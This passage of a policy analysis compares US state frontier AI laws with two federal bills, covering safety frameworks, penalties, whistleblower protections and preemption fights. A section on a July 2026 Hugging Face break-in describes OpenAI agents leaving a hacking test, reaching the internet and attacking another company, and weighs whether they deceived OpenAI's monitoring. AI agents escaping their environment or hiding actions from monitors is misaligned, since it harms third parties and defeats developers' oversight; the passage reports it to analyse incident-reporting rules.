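The bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, to report each year on how many IVOs exist and whether they can meet demand. Congress would learn if the system had stalled, but it would still have to act to fix it.

Industry takes the audits seriously. The Washington Examiner reports pushback against both the audits and the data-sharing requirements in the June draft. Companies may expect an agency to use powers like these eventually, even if the current Secretary would not.

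### What the federal texts leave out

The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the June draft omits the ownership filings that New York and Illinois require. The July bill adds them in much the same form as New York's. The bill would require a new filing every year and fine a developer $10,000 for each day it operated without one.

The June draft also doesn't clearly require large developers to report the risks of using their own models internally, though it would give them a confidential way to do so. The July bill restores the state laws' requirement that developers send a summary every three months or on another agreed schedule.

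| | State laws | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum content for frameworks | Required topics; New York may add rules | Commerce may set minimum quality | Commerce must set minimum requirements |
| Outside judgment on whether safeguards are adequate | None | Twice a year for large developers | At least twice a year for the very largest |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Every three months | A channel, but no clear duty | Every three months |
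| Ownership filings | New York and Illinois | None | Every year |
| Power to suspend a model | None | None | Secretary of Commerce |
| Main fines for smaller frontier developers | None | Only above $50 million in revenue | Yes |

One exception in the July bill would let developers delay publishing some transparency reports. If a developer releases a model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, it can send the report to the Under Secretary and publish it only when it releases the model without those obligations. The delay makes sense for a model that only a defense agency uses. It would be harder to justify if a developer gave hundreds of companies access under confidentiality agreements, since the public could go months without a report on a model already in wide use.

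### SB 53's first year

California's SB 53 has been in effect since January 2026, but there is little public evidence of its results. Developers have published frameworks, and Bullock says that xAI's competitors typically provide far more detail than xAI does. That difference suggests that some companies disclose more than SB 53 requires, and that the law only partly explains the better frameworks.

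Developers send their incident reports to California in confidence, and the state doesn't have to publish its first yearly summary until 2027, so outsiders can't yet tell whether it received many reports in 2026 or none. A low number would be hard to interpret anyway, because the law excludes most incidents in which nobody is hurt.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework called for. OpenAI read the commitment more narrowly and said it had complied. Whoever was right, the dispute shows a weakness in letting companies write the promises that the state enforces, because a company that words a promise loosely can defend itself more easily than one that is precise. Federal minimum requirements could help by making every developer state clearly what triggers each safeguard.

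Bullock mentions no fine or lawsuit in his account of the law's first five months. If California has enforced the law only lightly, it is less clearly a more reliable enforcer than the Commerce Department. Its remaining advantage is that its attorney general can sue now, without waiting for anyone to write a regulation.

### A framework published 30 days late

Suppose a large developer has to publish its first safety framework by March 1, 2028, and publishes it 30 days late. Both federal texts set a maximum of $1 million per violation and count each day as a separate violation, so the company could owe up to $30 million.

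The maximum state penalty depends on how a court counts violations, because California's law doesn't specify whether a month's delay is one violation or 30. If each day counted as a new violation, the maximum in either New York or Illinois would be $1 million for the first day and $87 million for the other 29, because both states set a higher limit for repeat violations.

| Law | Maximum if the delay is one violation | Maximum if each day is a violation |
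|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | $30 million |
| New York | $1 million | $88 million |
| Illinois | $1 million | $88 million |
| June draft and July bill | Does not apply | $30 million |

The Future of Privacy Forum says the federal penalties may be less stringent than the states', partly because the state laws don't clearly limit a continuing violation to $1 million a day. That is possible, but a court would probably treat a single late document as one violation, because legislators who want daily fines usually write them into the law, as Obernolte and Trahan did. The company would then owe the three states at most $3 million in total, a tenth of the federal maximum.

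These are upper limits. SB 53 ties the penalty to the severity of the violation, so a company that published a good framework a month late would probably pay much less. The federal daily fine matters more when a developer refuses to publish. After a year of refusal, the developer could owe $365 million, while a state that could prove only one violation might collect no more than $1 million. A federal court could also order the developer to comply.

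### The Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents is a real case for comparing the definitions of a critical safety incident. Suppose that the model was large enough to count as a frontier model, that nobody was physically hurt, that OpenAI discovered its agents' role on July 20, and that every law and proposal was already in force.

Nobody was hurt and the damage fell far short of a catastrophe, so the three state laws would require a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Finding an unexpected route to the internet is not necessarily deception, but the case for a report would be much stronger if the agents had hidden their actions from OpenAI's monitoring.

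The exception for tests designed to provoke such behaviour, which OpenAI might also invoke, probably wouldn't apply, because OpenAI was testing whether the agents could hack, not whether they would deceive their developer.

The July bill covers any "loss of control" of a frontier model, even if no one is hurt. Agents that leave a test and attack another company would almost certainly qualify. OpenAI's best objection would be that the bill covers only models "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce", and the model involved was an unreleased research model. That objection looks weak, because the agents reached another company's systems over the internet and several of the bill's provisions regulate internal use.

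The June draft also covered loss of control without injury and any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". The break-in would probably have met both definitions. But the second was so broad that it might also have covered a user tricking a chatbot into answering one forbidden question. CAISI could have received thousands of trivial reports and missed the serious ones. The sponsors wisely dropped the second definition in July.

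| Law | Would OpenAI have to report? | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Only if the agents deceived OpenAI | Office of Emergency Services | August 4 |
| New York | Only if the agents deceived OpenAI | New office in the Department of Financial Services | July 23 |
| Illinois | Only if the agents deceived OpenAI | Emergency management agency and attorney general | July 23 |
| June draft | Almost certainly | CAISI | August 4 |
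| July bill | Almost certainly | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | July 23 |

The 72-hour deadlines could fall even earlier, because the 72 hours can start before a company is certain. If OpenAI's engineers had good reason to suspect their agents on July 18, the report would be due on July 21.

State attorneys general who had opted in under the July bill would also receive the report. None of these reporting rules would require OpenAI to tell Hugging Face, even though the victim of a break-in may need the information sooner than any regulator.

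The July bill would also let officials act on the report. After a critical safety incident, the Under Secretary could order one of the largest developers (almost certainly including OpenAI) to undergo a special assessment by a licensed auditor. SB 53 gives California no similar power.

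## What would happen to whistleblower protections

State protections for AI whistleblowers would probably survive both the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act, because they govern how a company treats its staff rather than how it builds its models. But they would cover fewer reports, because SB 53 protects employees who report violations of its rules, and a company can't violate a rule that federal law has displaced. The June draft would add a federal protection for people who report illegal conduct, but the July bill would not.

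Frontier AI safety laws rely heavily on insiders because developers write their own safety frameworks and report their own incidents. If a company skips a test or hides an incident, its employees may be the only people who know.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after media coverage. That June he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal.

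### What SB 53 gives employees

SB 53 partly addresses that complaint. The Labor Code section it added, which FindLaw reproduces, bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a violation of the law's duties on developers. The same protection covers reports of a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law.

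The employee needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports. She can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate the problem. The law does not expressly protect her if she goes to a newspaper.

A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, says this definition could cover a few members of a safety team or a large share of the company. In the Labor Code, a critical safety incident includes a theft of model weights that causes only property loss, so people who work on information security might qualify. A court may have to decide who is covered.

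The law's whistleblower protections exclude contractors, although AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Lawmakers removed contractors while amending the bill, according to a California Legislature analysis. LawAI also criticises the high threshold for reportable dangers. A catastrophic risk must threaten more than 50 people or $1 billion in property, so the danger provision does not protect an employee who expects a model to contribute to 49 deaths.

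Every frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights, either through workplace notices or in writing once a year. Large developers must also provide a way to report concerns anonymously inside the company. They must send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report, and share reports every quarter with officers and directors, except those accused in a report.

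An employee may use SB 53's internal reporting channel if she believes in good faith that a danger exists, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. If the company identified the sender of a sincere but poorly supported report, it could punish her without violating the ban. SB 53 doesn't expressly forbid companies from trying to identify her.

An employee who sues must show that her report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for a legitimate reason. This matters because employers can usually offer another explanation. In January 2026, according to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague, which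 she denies. SB 53's danger provision still might not have helped her, because her concerns included child safety, which the law doesn't treat as a catastrophic risk.

A court can grant temporary relief while the case continues, and it must consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other employees from speaking up. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticizes the law for having no remedies of its own and no deadline for suing. LawAI explains that SB 53 relies on remedies already in the Labor Code, including damages. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is little for a company with $500 million in revenue, so the employee's own lawsuit is the greater deterrent.

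California also has a general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects any employee in any industry who reports a violation of law to the government. An engineer outside the safety team is therefore protected if she reports that her company broke SB 53, but not if she reports a danger that breaks no law.

### Illinois and New York

Illinois's SB 315 gives covered employees much the same protection as SB 53, including notice of their rights and an anonymous internal channel, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The notice and the channel are the bill's most useful additions, because the state's general Whistleblower Act already goes further than California's. Since January 2025, the Illinois act has protected employees who tell a government agency about a practice they believe in good faith poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

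New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. As introduced in March 2025, the bill would have barred developers from retaliating against employees who reported a risk of critical harm, but lawmakers removed that provision before passing the bill that June. The 2026 amendments did not restore it.

New York employees lost less than this history suggests. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects employees and many independent contractors in every industry who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. LawAI notes that a serious danger to even one person can be enough. An employee must make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor before going to a public agency, with exceptions that include some imminent dangers.

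### Whether the protections would survive

The June draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. A developer could argue that this includes SB 53's whistleblower section because the section applies only to frontier developers and helps the state enforce rules about their models. But under the draft, development means work on a model before deployment, which does not include firing an employee.

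The section would probably survive even if courts considered its practical effects, as Bullock expects, because a company can obey it without changing how it trains or tests a model. The general statutes in all three states are even safer because the draft expressly preserves laws of general applicability.

The July bill's ban on "new substantive obligations" covers only catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Neither section 9(b) nor the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office mentions whistleblowing. A developer could argue that the ban covers a rule protecting employees who report incidents, because that rule concerns incident reporting. The better reading is that the bill preempts duties to make reports, while SB 53's whistleblower protections stop a company from punishing people who make their own reports.

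The monthly updates that SB 53 requires as part of its internal channel are more vulnerable. The July bill would preempt duties to disclose, to a state or anyone else, how a developer handles catastrophic risks. Read literally, that includes telling an employee how the company responded to her warning about a bioweapon. A court might find it absurd to treat an internal message as public transparency. The bill's existing savings clause covers general laws but excludes laws that target AI developers, so it wouldn't protect SB 53's whistleblower section. Congress could avoid the dispute by adding a savings clause for whistleblower laws.

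Trahan's November outline sets a federal floor, so state whistleblower rules should survive, particularly if the federal law has no equivalent. Without the full text of her new bill, it is unclear whether it would include federal whistleblower protections.

### Reports about rules that no longer apply

Even if SB 53's whistleblower section survived, preemption could make it less useful. Suppose the July bill became law on March 1, 2027, and displaced California's framework requirement. In June, an employee learns that her company has stopped running a bioweapons test it promised in its framework, and she tells the attorney general. The company's conduct would violate SB 53 today, but after preemption it might not violate any law, because the company would not need a federal framework until March 1, 2028.

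A whistleblower might still have a claim if she reasonably believed that the California duty remained in force. That belief would be easier to defend while courts were deciding whether "new" obligations include existing ones. But few people would want to risk their jobs on a disputed point of preemption law.

Much of this gap would close once the federal duties began. California's general statute protects employees who report violations of federal as well as state law, so it would cover an employee who reported a breach of the federal framework duty, even though the July bill has no such protection. Employees would still be unprotected when reporting on duties that Congress had displaced without replacing. For example, a developer that is large under SB 53 but too small for the federal framework duty could abandon its framework, and an employee who revealed this would be reporting lawful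 conduct.

The danger provision would survive preemption better, because it doesn't require the company to have violated anything. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* shows that the provision uses the definitions of a frontier developer and a foundation model from the part of SB 53 that regulates developers. Those definitions impose no duties, so they should remain usable even if Congress preempts the surrounding duties.

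### The protection in the June draft

Section 113 of the June draft would prohibit retaliation against people who report an "AI violation", which it defines as a violation of federal law related to developing, deploying or operating AI. It would cover former employees and independent contractors, and let them report to regulators, law enforcement, members of Congress or people inside the company who can address the problem.

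The remedies are stronger than California's. A whistleblower who won would get her job back and twice the pay she had lost, with interest, as well as compensation and legal fees. If she earned $300,000 a year and was out of work for 18 months, she would receive $900,000 in back pay instead of $450,000. The company couldn't make her waive these rights or force her into private arbitration first.

Bullock thinks section 113 adds little, because state laws, including California's, already protect reports of illegal conduct. That is mostly right for employees in California, but he overlooks the contractors California doesn't protect. His more serious objection is that the section doesn't protect someone who reports a danger that breaks no law. The sponsors' summary, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, also mentions only violations of federal AI law.

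Section 113 of *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) also covers "any other lawful disclosure or protected conduct" under two paragraphs of the law that protects federal civil servants. One of those paragraphs covers reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". An AI company's employee could argue for a broader reading of section 113 that protects her when she reports such a danger.

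The company would answer that those paragraphs protect federal employees and job applicants, and she is neither. Her best reply is that section 113 regulates private employment, so the reference would do very little unless it applied to private workers. A court could decide either way, and an employee shouldn't have to guess whether she is protected. Bullock reports that Trahan's office seemed open to fixing the section.

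The sponsors left the whistleblower section out of the July bill. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that they had split the June draft into separate bills and sent each to the House committee responsible for its subject. That may explain the omission, since a rule about retaliation at work may have seemed out of place in a bill about frontier models. Obernolte said in September that the pieces could be recombined for a vote in December, which would give the sponsors a chance to put a whistleblower section back.

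### Grassley's bill

The obvious candidate is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced on May 15, 2025. Bullock calls it the "gold standard" for federal legislation on the subject. Its remedies are nearly identical to section 113's, but it protects many more kinds of reports.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) defines an AI violation to include a company's failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The company need not have broken another law, and no minimum number of people must be at risk. The bill also protects reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, even if no theft has happened. It contains no preemption clause, so SB 53's protections would remain in effect alongside it.

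The wording about a company's response limits which reports are protected. An employee who reports that a model is dangerous is not reporting a failure to respond if the developer is already taking adequate precautions. To be protected, she would need a reasonable belief that the precautions were inadequate.

Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* recommends extending the bill to protect workers who report companies for ignoring their own safety protocols. SB 53 already makes it illegal for a large developer to break its published framework, so the change would matter most if Congress displaced that duty without replacing it. The whistleblower group AIWI supports the bill but notes that it protects only current and former employees and contractors.

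Whistleblowers could also misread the deadlines. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says the bill gives them six years to bring a claim, but that limit applies to suing in federal court. They must first complain to the Labor Department and wait 180 days for a decision. That complaint follows the procedures of an aviation whistleblower law, which gives workers only 90 days to file. Someone who waited a year might therefore lose her claim. The June draft copied the same procedure, so its sponsors would need to fix it there too.

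The bill has support from both parties. By May 2026 it had seven Senate sponsors, three Republicans and four Democrats, according to BillTrack50, and Obernolte is a co-sponsor in the House. In late September, Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. Legal 500 described it as still pending on November 5. Like the July bill, it will expire on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

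### An employee who reports a lawful danger

Suppose a biologist in San Francisco tests models for a large frontier developer. She finds that a new model gives expert-level help in making a pathogen that could kill thousands of people. The company's framework sets such a lax threshold that releasing the model would not violate it, and the company has met every other legal duty. Her managers refuse to add safeguards. She tells the FBI, and the company fires her.

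SB 53 protects her because assessing this kind of risk is her job, help with a biological weapon is on the law's list, and the FBI is a federal authority. California's general statute does not protect her, because she has not reported a violation of law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act does not protect her either. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that this federal law covers disclosures about securities violations at public companies.

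If Congress passed the June draft, SB 53 would probably still protect the whistleblower, but her federal claim would depend on the disputed reference to civil servants. Under the July bill, she would have no federal claim, only SB 53's protection. Grassley's bill would protect her because her managers refused to act.

The result changes if someone else at the company makes the same report. This table shows whom each law or bill would itself protect, assuming that it applied to their workplace:

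| Law or bill | Employee who tests models | Engineer with no safety role | Contractor who tests models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| California's general statute | No | No | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Probably | Probably not | Unclear |
| Illinois's general statute | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| RAISE Act | No | No | No |
| New York's general statute | Yes | Yes | Yes, in most cases |
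| June draft | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| July bill | No | No | No |
| Grassley's bill | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Her protection also depends on which agency she tells. A report to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, would still count as a report to a federal authority, which SB 53 requires. But Grassley's bill protects reports to regulators and law enforcement, and CAISI is currently neither. The bill's sponsors could easily add it.

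The biologist would have much weaker protection if she worked for the same company in Texas. SB 53 covers only employment under California law, and in *Austin v. HealthTrust* (1998) the Texas Supreme Court declined to create a general protection for whistleblowers in private companies. She would lose little from preemption because she would have almost no state protection to begin with. She would gain a clear right to report the danger only if Congress passed Grassley's bill or a similar one.

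## Whether preemption campaigns aim at frontier safety laws or algorithmic discrimination laws

The Trump administration has opposed both kinds of state law, but its lawyers and agencies have concentrated on Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which is unfair treatment by automated decisions in areas such as hiring and lending. Its most direct intervention against a frontier safety bill was a one-sentence memo to a legislator in Utah. Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act would instead displace state frontier safety duties and leave discrimination laws in place.

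### Whom the two kinds of law bind

Colorado enacted its AI Act, SB 24-205, in May 2024. The act covered "high-risk" systems, those that play a substantial part in decisions about jobs, schooling, health care and similar matters. Companies that built such systems had to use reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026). Companies that used them had to adopt a risk-management policy and assess the systems' effects every year. *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (Cahill, 2026) gives the maximum penalty as $20,000 per violation.

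The act never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026 and then replaced it with SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on May 14. The new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments. It mostly requires companies to tell people about automated decisions and let them challenge the results.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) typically binds someone like a Denver landlord who uses software to score rental applicants. From January 1, 2027, the landlord must tell applicants about the software. If the score contributes to a rejection, the landlord has 30 days to explain its role, and the applicant can ask for a person to reconsider the decision where that is commercially reasonable. The law applies these duties in seven areas, including housing, jobs, insurance and lending, and its definitions set no minimum revenue or computing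 power.

SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 place their heaviest duties on only a handful of companies and require nothing of landlords. Colorado's law, by contrast, could apply to thousands of employers, lenders and landlords, as well as the companies that sell them software.

Frontier developers can mostly stay outside Colorado's law. It excludes a general chatbot if nobody markets or configures it for these decisions and its usage policy forbids using it for them. But a developer that sold a hiring tool built on its frontier model would have duties under both frontier safety and algorithmic discrimination laws.

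| | Frontier safety laws | Colorado's 2024 act | Colorado's 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Companies that build or use "high-risk" systems | Companies that sell or use tools that materially influence decisions about people |
| Harm | Catastrophes, such as an attack with a bioweapon | Unlawful discrimination | Decisions that people cannot understand or correct |
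| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Take reasonable care, assess impacts yearly | Give notice, explain decisions, offer human review |
| In force | California since January 2026, New York and Illinois from January 2027 | Never | From January 2027 |

### Colorado as the named target

Trump singled out Colorado in Executive Order 14365. He wrote that its AI law "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups, according to Colorado Politics' *Trump targets Colorado AI law with executive order* (2025). That objection doesn't apply to SB 53, which has no rules about how models treat different groups.

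On April 9, 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act. According to Cahill, xAI claimed that the act violated free speech, regulated business outside Colorado, used terms too vague to follow, and denied equal protection of the law. The Justice Department moved to join the suit on April 24 and raised only the equal protection claim. It objected that the act required companies to prevent unintentional differences between groups but exempted some programs that treat groups differently to increase diversity (Justice Department, 2026).

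A magistrate judge paused enforcement of Colorado's AI act on April 27, but Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026) reports that both sides had asked for the pause. When Polis signed the act's replacement, no court had ruled on whether the original was constitutional.

The federal government was only partly responsible for that change. Polis had complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed the original act, and he formed a working group to revise it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The group published its proposal on March 17, three weeks before xAI sued. Polis had also initially supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws, according to Axios' *Colorado bucks Trump's AI order* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine lists the lawsuit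 and heavy industry pushback among the reasons for the new law. Colorado was easier to influence than California or New York would be, because its governor wanted a lighter law.

Federal opposition continued after Colorado replaced its law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) repeatedly cited the new law in its July proposal on AI accuracy. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the FTC thinks the new law, like the old one, exposes AI companies to liability when customers use their products in discriminatory ways. But Colorado narrowed that liability, so developers generally aren't liable if a customer uses a system outside its intended or documented purpose.

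The April court order also covers the replacement law. Colorado's attorney general may not pursue any violation that occurs before the court rules on xAI's next request for an injunction, or within 14 days after the ruling. If the court hadn't ruled by mid-January 2027, the attorney general could not pursue a landlord for ignoring the new notice requirement that month.

It's unclear when xAI had to make that request. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) ordered xAI to file within 28 days of "final adoption of rulemaking implementing SB24-205 or any legislation that may replace" it. Davis Wright Tremaine read that as a June 11 deadline, 28 days after Polis signed the law. But it could also mean 28 days after the attorney general adopts rules for the new law, which he must do by January 1.

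### What the choice of lawsuits reveals

These actions are good evidence that discrimination laws are the main target, but the Justice Department's lawsuits are weaker evidence than they seem because the department joined a case that xAI had already brought. Only a frontier developer could easily bring a similar case against SB 53, and the legal arguments would be harder. The lack of a suit against SB 53 may therefore have more to do with opportunity than with the department's view of the law.

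The department may simply be supporting the cases that willing plaintiffs bring, and its next known step fits this explanation. *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the department backed xAI against a Minnesota law that bans AI tools for making fake nude images of people. That law concerns neither catastrophic risk nor discrimination. A federal judge refused to block it on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, and xAI appealed, according to *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* (AI Challenge Watch, 2026).

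### The White House memo on Utah's frontier bill

Utah's HB 286 is the best evidence that the administration also opposes frontier safety laws. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, introduced the bill in January 2026. HB 286, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), closely follows SB 53. Large frontier developers would have had to publish and follow a safety plan, report incidents within 15 days, and send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The bill was stricter than SB 53 on stolen model weights, because developers would have had to report a theft even if nobody was hurt. It would also have required child protection plans for chatbots that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users.

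A House committee approved the bill 8–0, with two members not voting, according to the Utah House of Representatives (2026). On February 12, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The letter, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), gives no other argument. A source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that White House officials had also talked to Fiefia several times in the previous two weeks, and that one told him no change would satisfy the administration.

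HB 286 had no duties concerning discrimination, so the complaint about Colorado can't explain the memo. The bill's child-safety half probably doesn't explain it either, since Trump had told his advisers not to propose preempting state child-safety laws. Utah's House speaker, Mike Schultz, said he understood the federal concerns but the House would "for sure" go ahead with a separate companion-chatbot bill, according to Route Fifty's *As White House blocks Utah AI bill, other chatbot and deepfake regulations* (2026). He evidently did not think the White House objected to protecting children from chatbots.

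That leaves the frontier duties. The public radio station KUER (2026) reports that the bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, said the White House had raised national security concerns, but he did not explain them when asked. Fiefia had told the committee that his bill did not touch AI development and only required companies to explain their safety plans and report incidents. The law firm Mintz (2026) quotes a joint letter in which a group of Republican state lawmakers objected to the pressure on Utah and other states.

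Accounts differ on where the bill died and when the House set it aside. Broadband Breakfast says it died in the Senate, but BillTrack50 shows that it never left the House, which filed it among its failed bills on March 6. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) says the House set the bill aside days after the memo, but the legislative history in FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026) dates that step to February 5, a week before the memo.

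If the legislative history is right, the memo can't have caused the House to set the bill aside, although the earlier conversations might have. The memo could still have discouraged members from taking the bill up again. The memo did Fiefia little visible harm with Republican voters, who chose him over a sitting state senator in June by 69.5 percent to 30.5 percent.

### Opposition to the California and New York laws

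The administration has said less publicly about the enacted frontier laws. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, criticized SB 53 for adding to a patchwork of state rules, Axios reports. Trump also instructed the Commerce Department to look for laws that compel disclosure, a description that fits SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

Industry has fought the RAISE Act more openly. Its lobbyists sought a weaker version, and its political donors opposed Alex Bores, the Assembly sponsor, when he ran for Congress. In November 2025, Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include a16z and OpenAI president Greg Brockman, named Bores as its first target. Donors who cared only about rules on hiring and lending would have had little reason to single out the sponsor of a frontier law. But a campaign against one candidate is also a warning to legislators considering any kind of AI law,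 so it doesn't prove that frontier laws were the donors' main concern.

The evidence best fits a general opposition to state AI regulation, with each campaign choosing a target suited to its methods. Government lawyers had a constitutional argument against Colorado's law and a willing plaintiff. In Utah, a Republican White House could hope to stop a bill by contacting Republican legislators, without going to court.

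### Whether the target moved after Mythos

Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, after Trump had named Colorado in his order and the White House had opposed HB 286. Bullock writes that until then, officials had engaged with AI's security risks mainly by "attempting to preempt state AI safety laws". After the announcement, Trump ordered voluntary reviews of frontier models in June and chose the National Security Agency to lead them. Senior officials also considered requiring a licence before release, similar to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of drugs.

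The main federal actions against particular state laws after April concerned Colorado and Minnesota. This is consistent with officials losing interest in fighting frontier laws, but the timing makes it weak evidence. The Justice Department joined the Colorado case within weeks of the Mythos announcement, and xAI had already chosen which law to challenge. Arnold & Porter (2026), another law firm, explains that the FTC was carrying out an instruction Trump gave in December. The FTC's criticism of Colorado's revised law is more informative because it came after both Mythos and the repeal, and it shows that at least one agency was still pursuing discrimination laws in July.

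Mythos made Congress more likely to preempt frontier safety laws, because it motivated Trahan to support a preemption bill. She and Obernolte wanted the federal government to impose duties similar to the state ones they would displace, so they were not hostile to those duties.

An official who thinks catastrophic risk is exaggerated may want to remove SB 53 as a needless burden, while one who takes the risk seriously may want to remove it because they see national security as a federal job. They would disagree about what should replace it. The change in attitudes after Mythos therefore makes federal safety duties more likely, but it doesn't make the state laws less likely to be preempted.

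### Why the target matters

A clause that Congress writes with one kind of law in mind can easily override the other. The 2025 moratorium would have stopped California from enforcing SB 53, along with every discrimination law that specifically regulated AI. The June draft has the reverse problem. Its federal duties concern frontier models, but Bullock expects that its ban on regulating development could also apply to Colorado's SB 189.

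The text of SB 189 suggests that this would happen only in part. The most exposed provision requires developers of decision tools to tell their customers the categories of training data used and the tools' known limitations. The landlord's duty to notify applicants concerns use of the tool, so it should survive, but the landlord might then have to explain a rejection without knowing much about the software. The June draft has no rules on algorithmic discrimination, as the French technology site Clubic (2026) points out, so Congress would not replace the lost information.

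Lawsuits against algorithmic discrimination laws can also affect frontier safety laws. If a court accepted the Justice Department's equal protection argument against Colorado, SB 53 would be unaffected. xAI's free speech claim is more dangerous to frontier laws because it also challenges a requirement to disclose how a company reduces risks. If xAI won on that point, a developer could cite the ruling to challenge California's requirement that developers publish a safety framework.

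A narrow bill has the opposite drawback for industry, because it would leave most state AI laws in place. The Institute for Family Studies counted 33 state laws on private AI development and use through 2025, of which at most two were frontier safety laws. A company that sells tenant-screening software would gain nothing from the FRONTIER Act and would still have to comply with SB 189.

This may help explain why trade groups that campaigned hard for preemption were less enthusiastic about the July bill than several safety groups were. Obernolte could win more support from the trade groups by extending the clause to laws like Colorado's, but that would revive state legislators' main objection to the June draft.

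## Whether states or Washington have made the rules on catastrophic AI risk since 2023

In the United States, only states have enacted statutes that require developers to manage catastrophic AI risk, and most of the wording comes from California. The federal government has mostly relied on voluntary commitments and executive orders, which the next president can cancel. But in 2023 it imposed the country's first binding duty on frontier developers, and in June 2026 it forced Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide, a power that no state frontier law gives to an official.

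Opponents of preemption often say that states acted while Congress did nothing. Brad Carson of ARI calls state lawmakers a backstop in technology policy while Congress "has stalled on creating guardrails", Roll Call reports. He is right about Congress, but presidents and federal agencies have acted without it. This table shows which of the main measures a developer could not legally ignore:

| Date | Measure | Made by | Binding on developers? |
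|---|---|---|---|
| July and September 2023 | Safety promises by 15 companies | White House | No |
| October 2023 | Reporting rule in Executive Order 14110 | President Biden | Yes, until January 2025 |
| From August 2024 | Agreements to test models before release | Commerce Department | No |
| January 2025 | Export controls on model weights | Commerce Department | On paper, but never enforced |
| September 2025 | SB 53 | California | Yes, since January 2026 |
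| December 2025 | RAISE Act | New York | Yes, from January 2027 |
| June 2, 2026 | Order on reviewing new models | President Trump | No |
| June 12, 2026 | Export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Yes, on one company for 18 days |
| July 2026 | SB 315 | Illinois | Yes, from January 2027 |
| September 29, 2026 | Accord on "super intelligence" | White House and six companies | No |

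### Biden's reporting rule

In July 2023, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and three other companies promised the Biden White House that they would test their models before release and protect the weights from theft. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, made similar promises that September. The companies would face no punishment for breaking these promises, according to The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord*.

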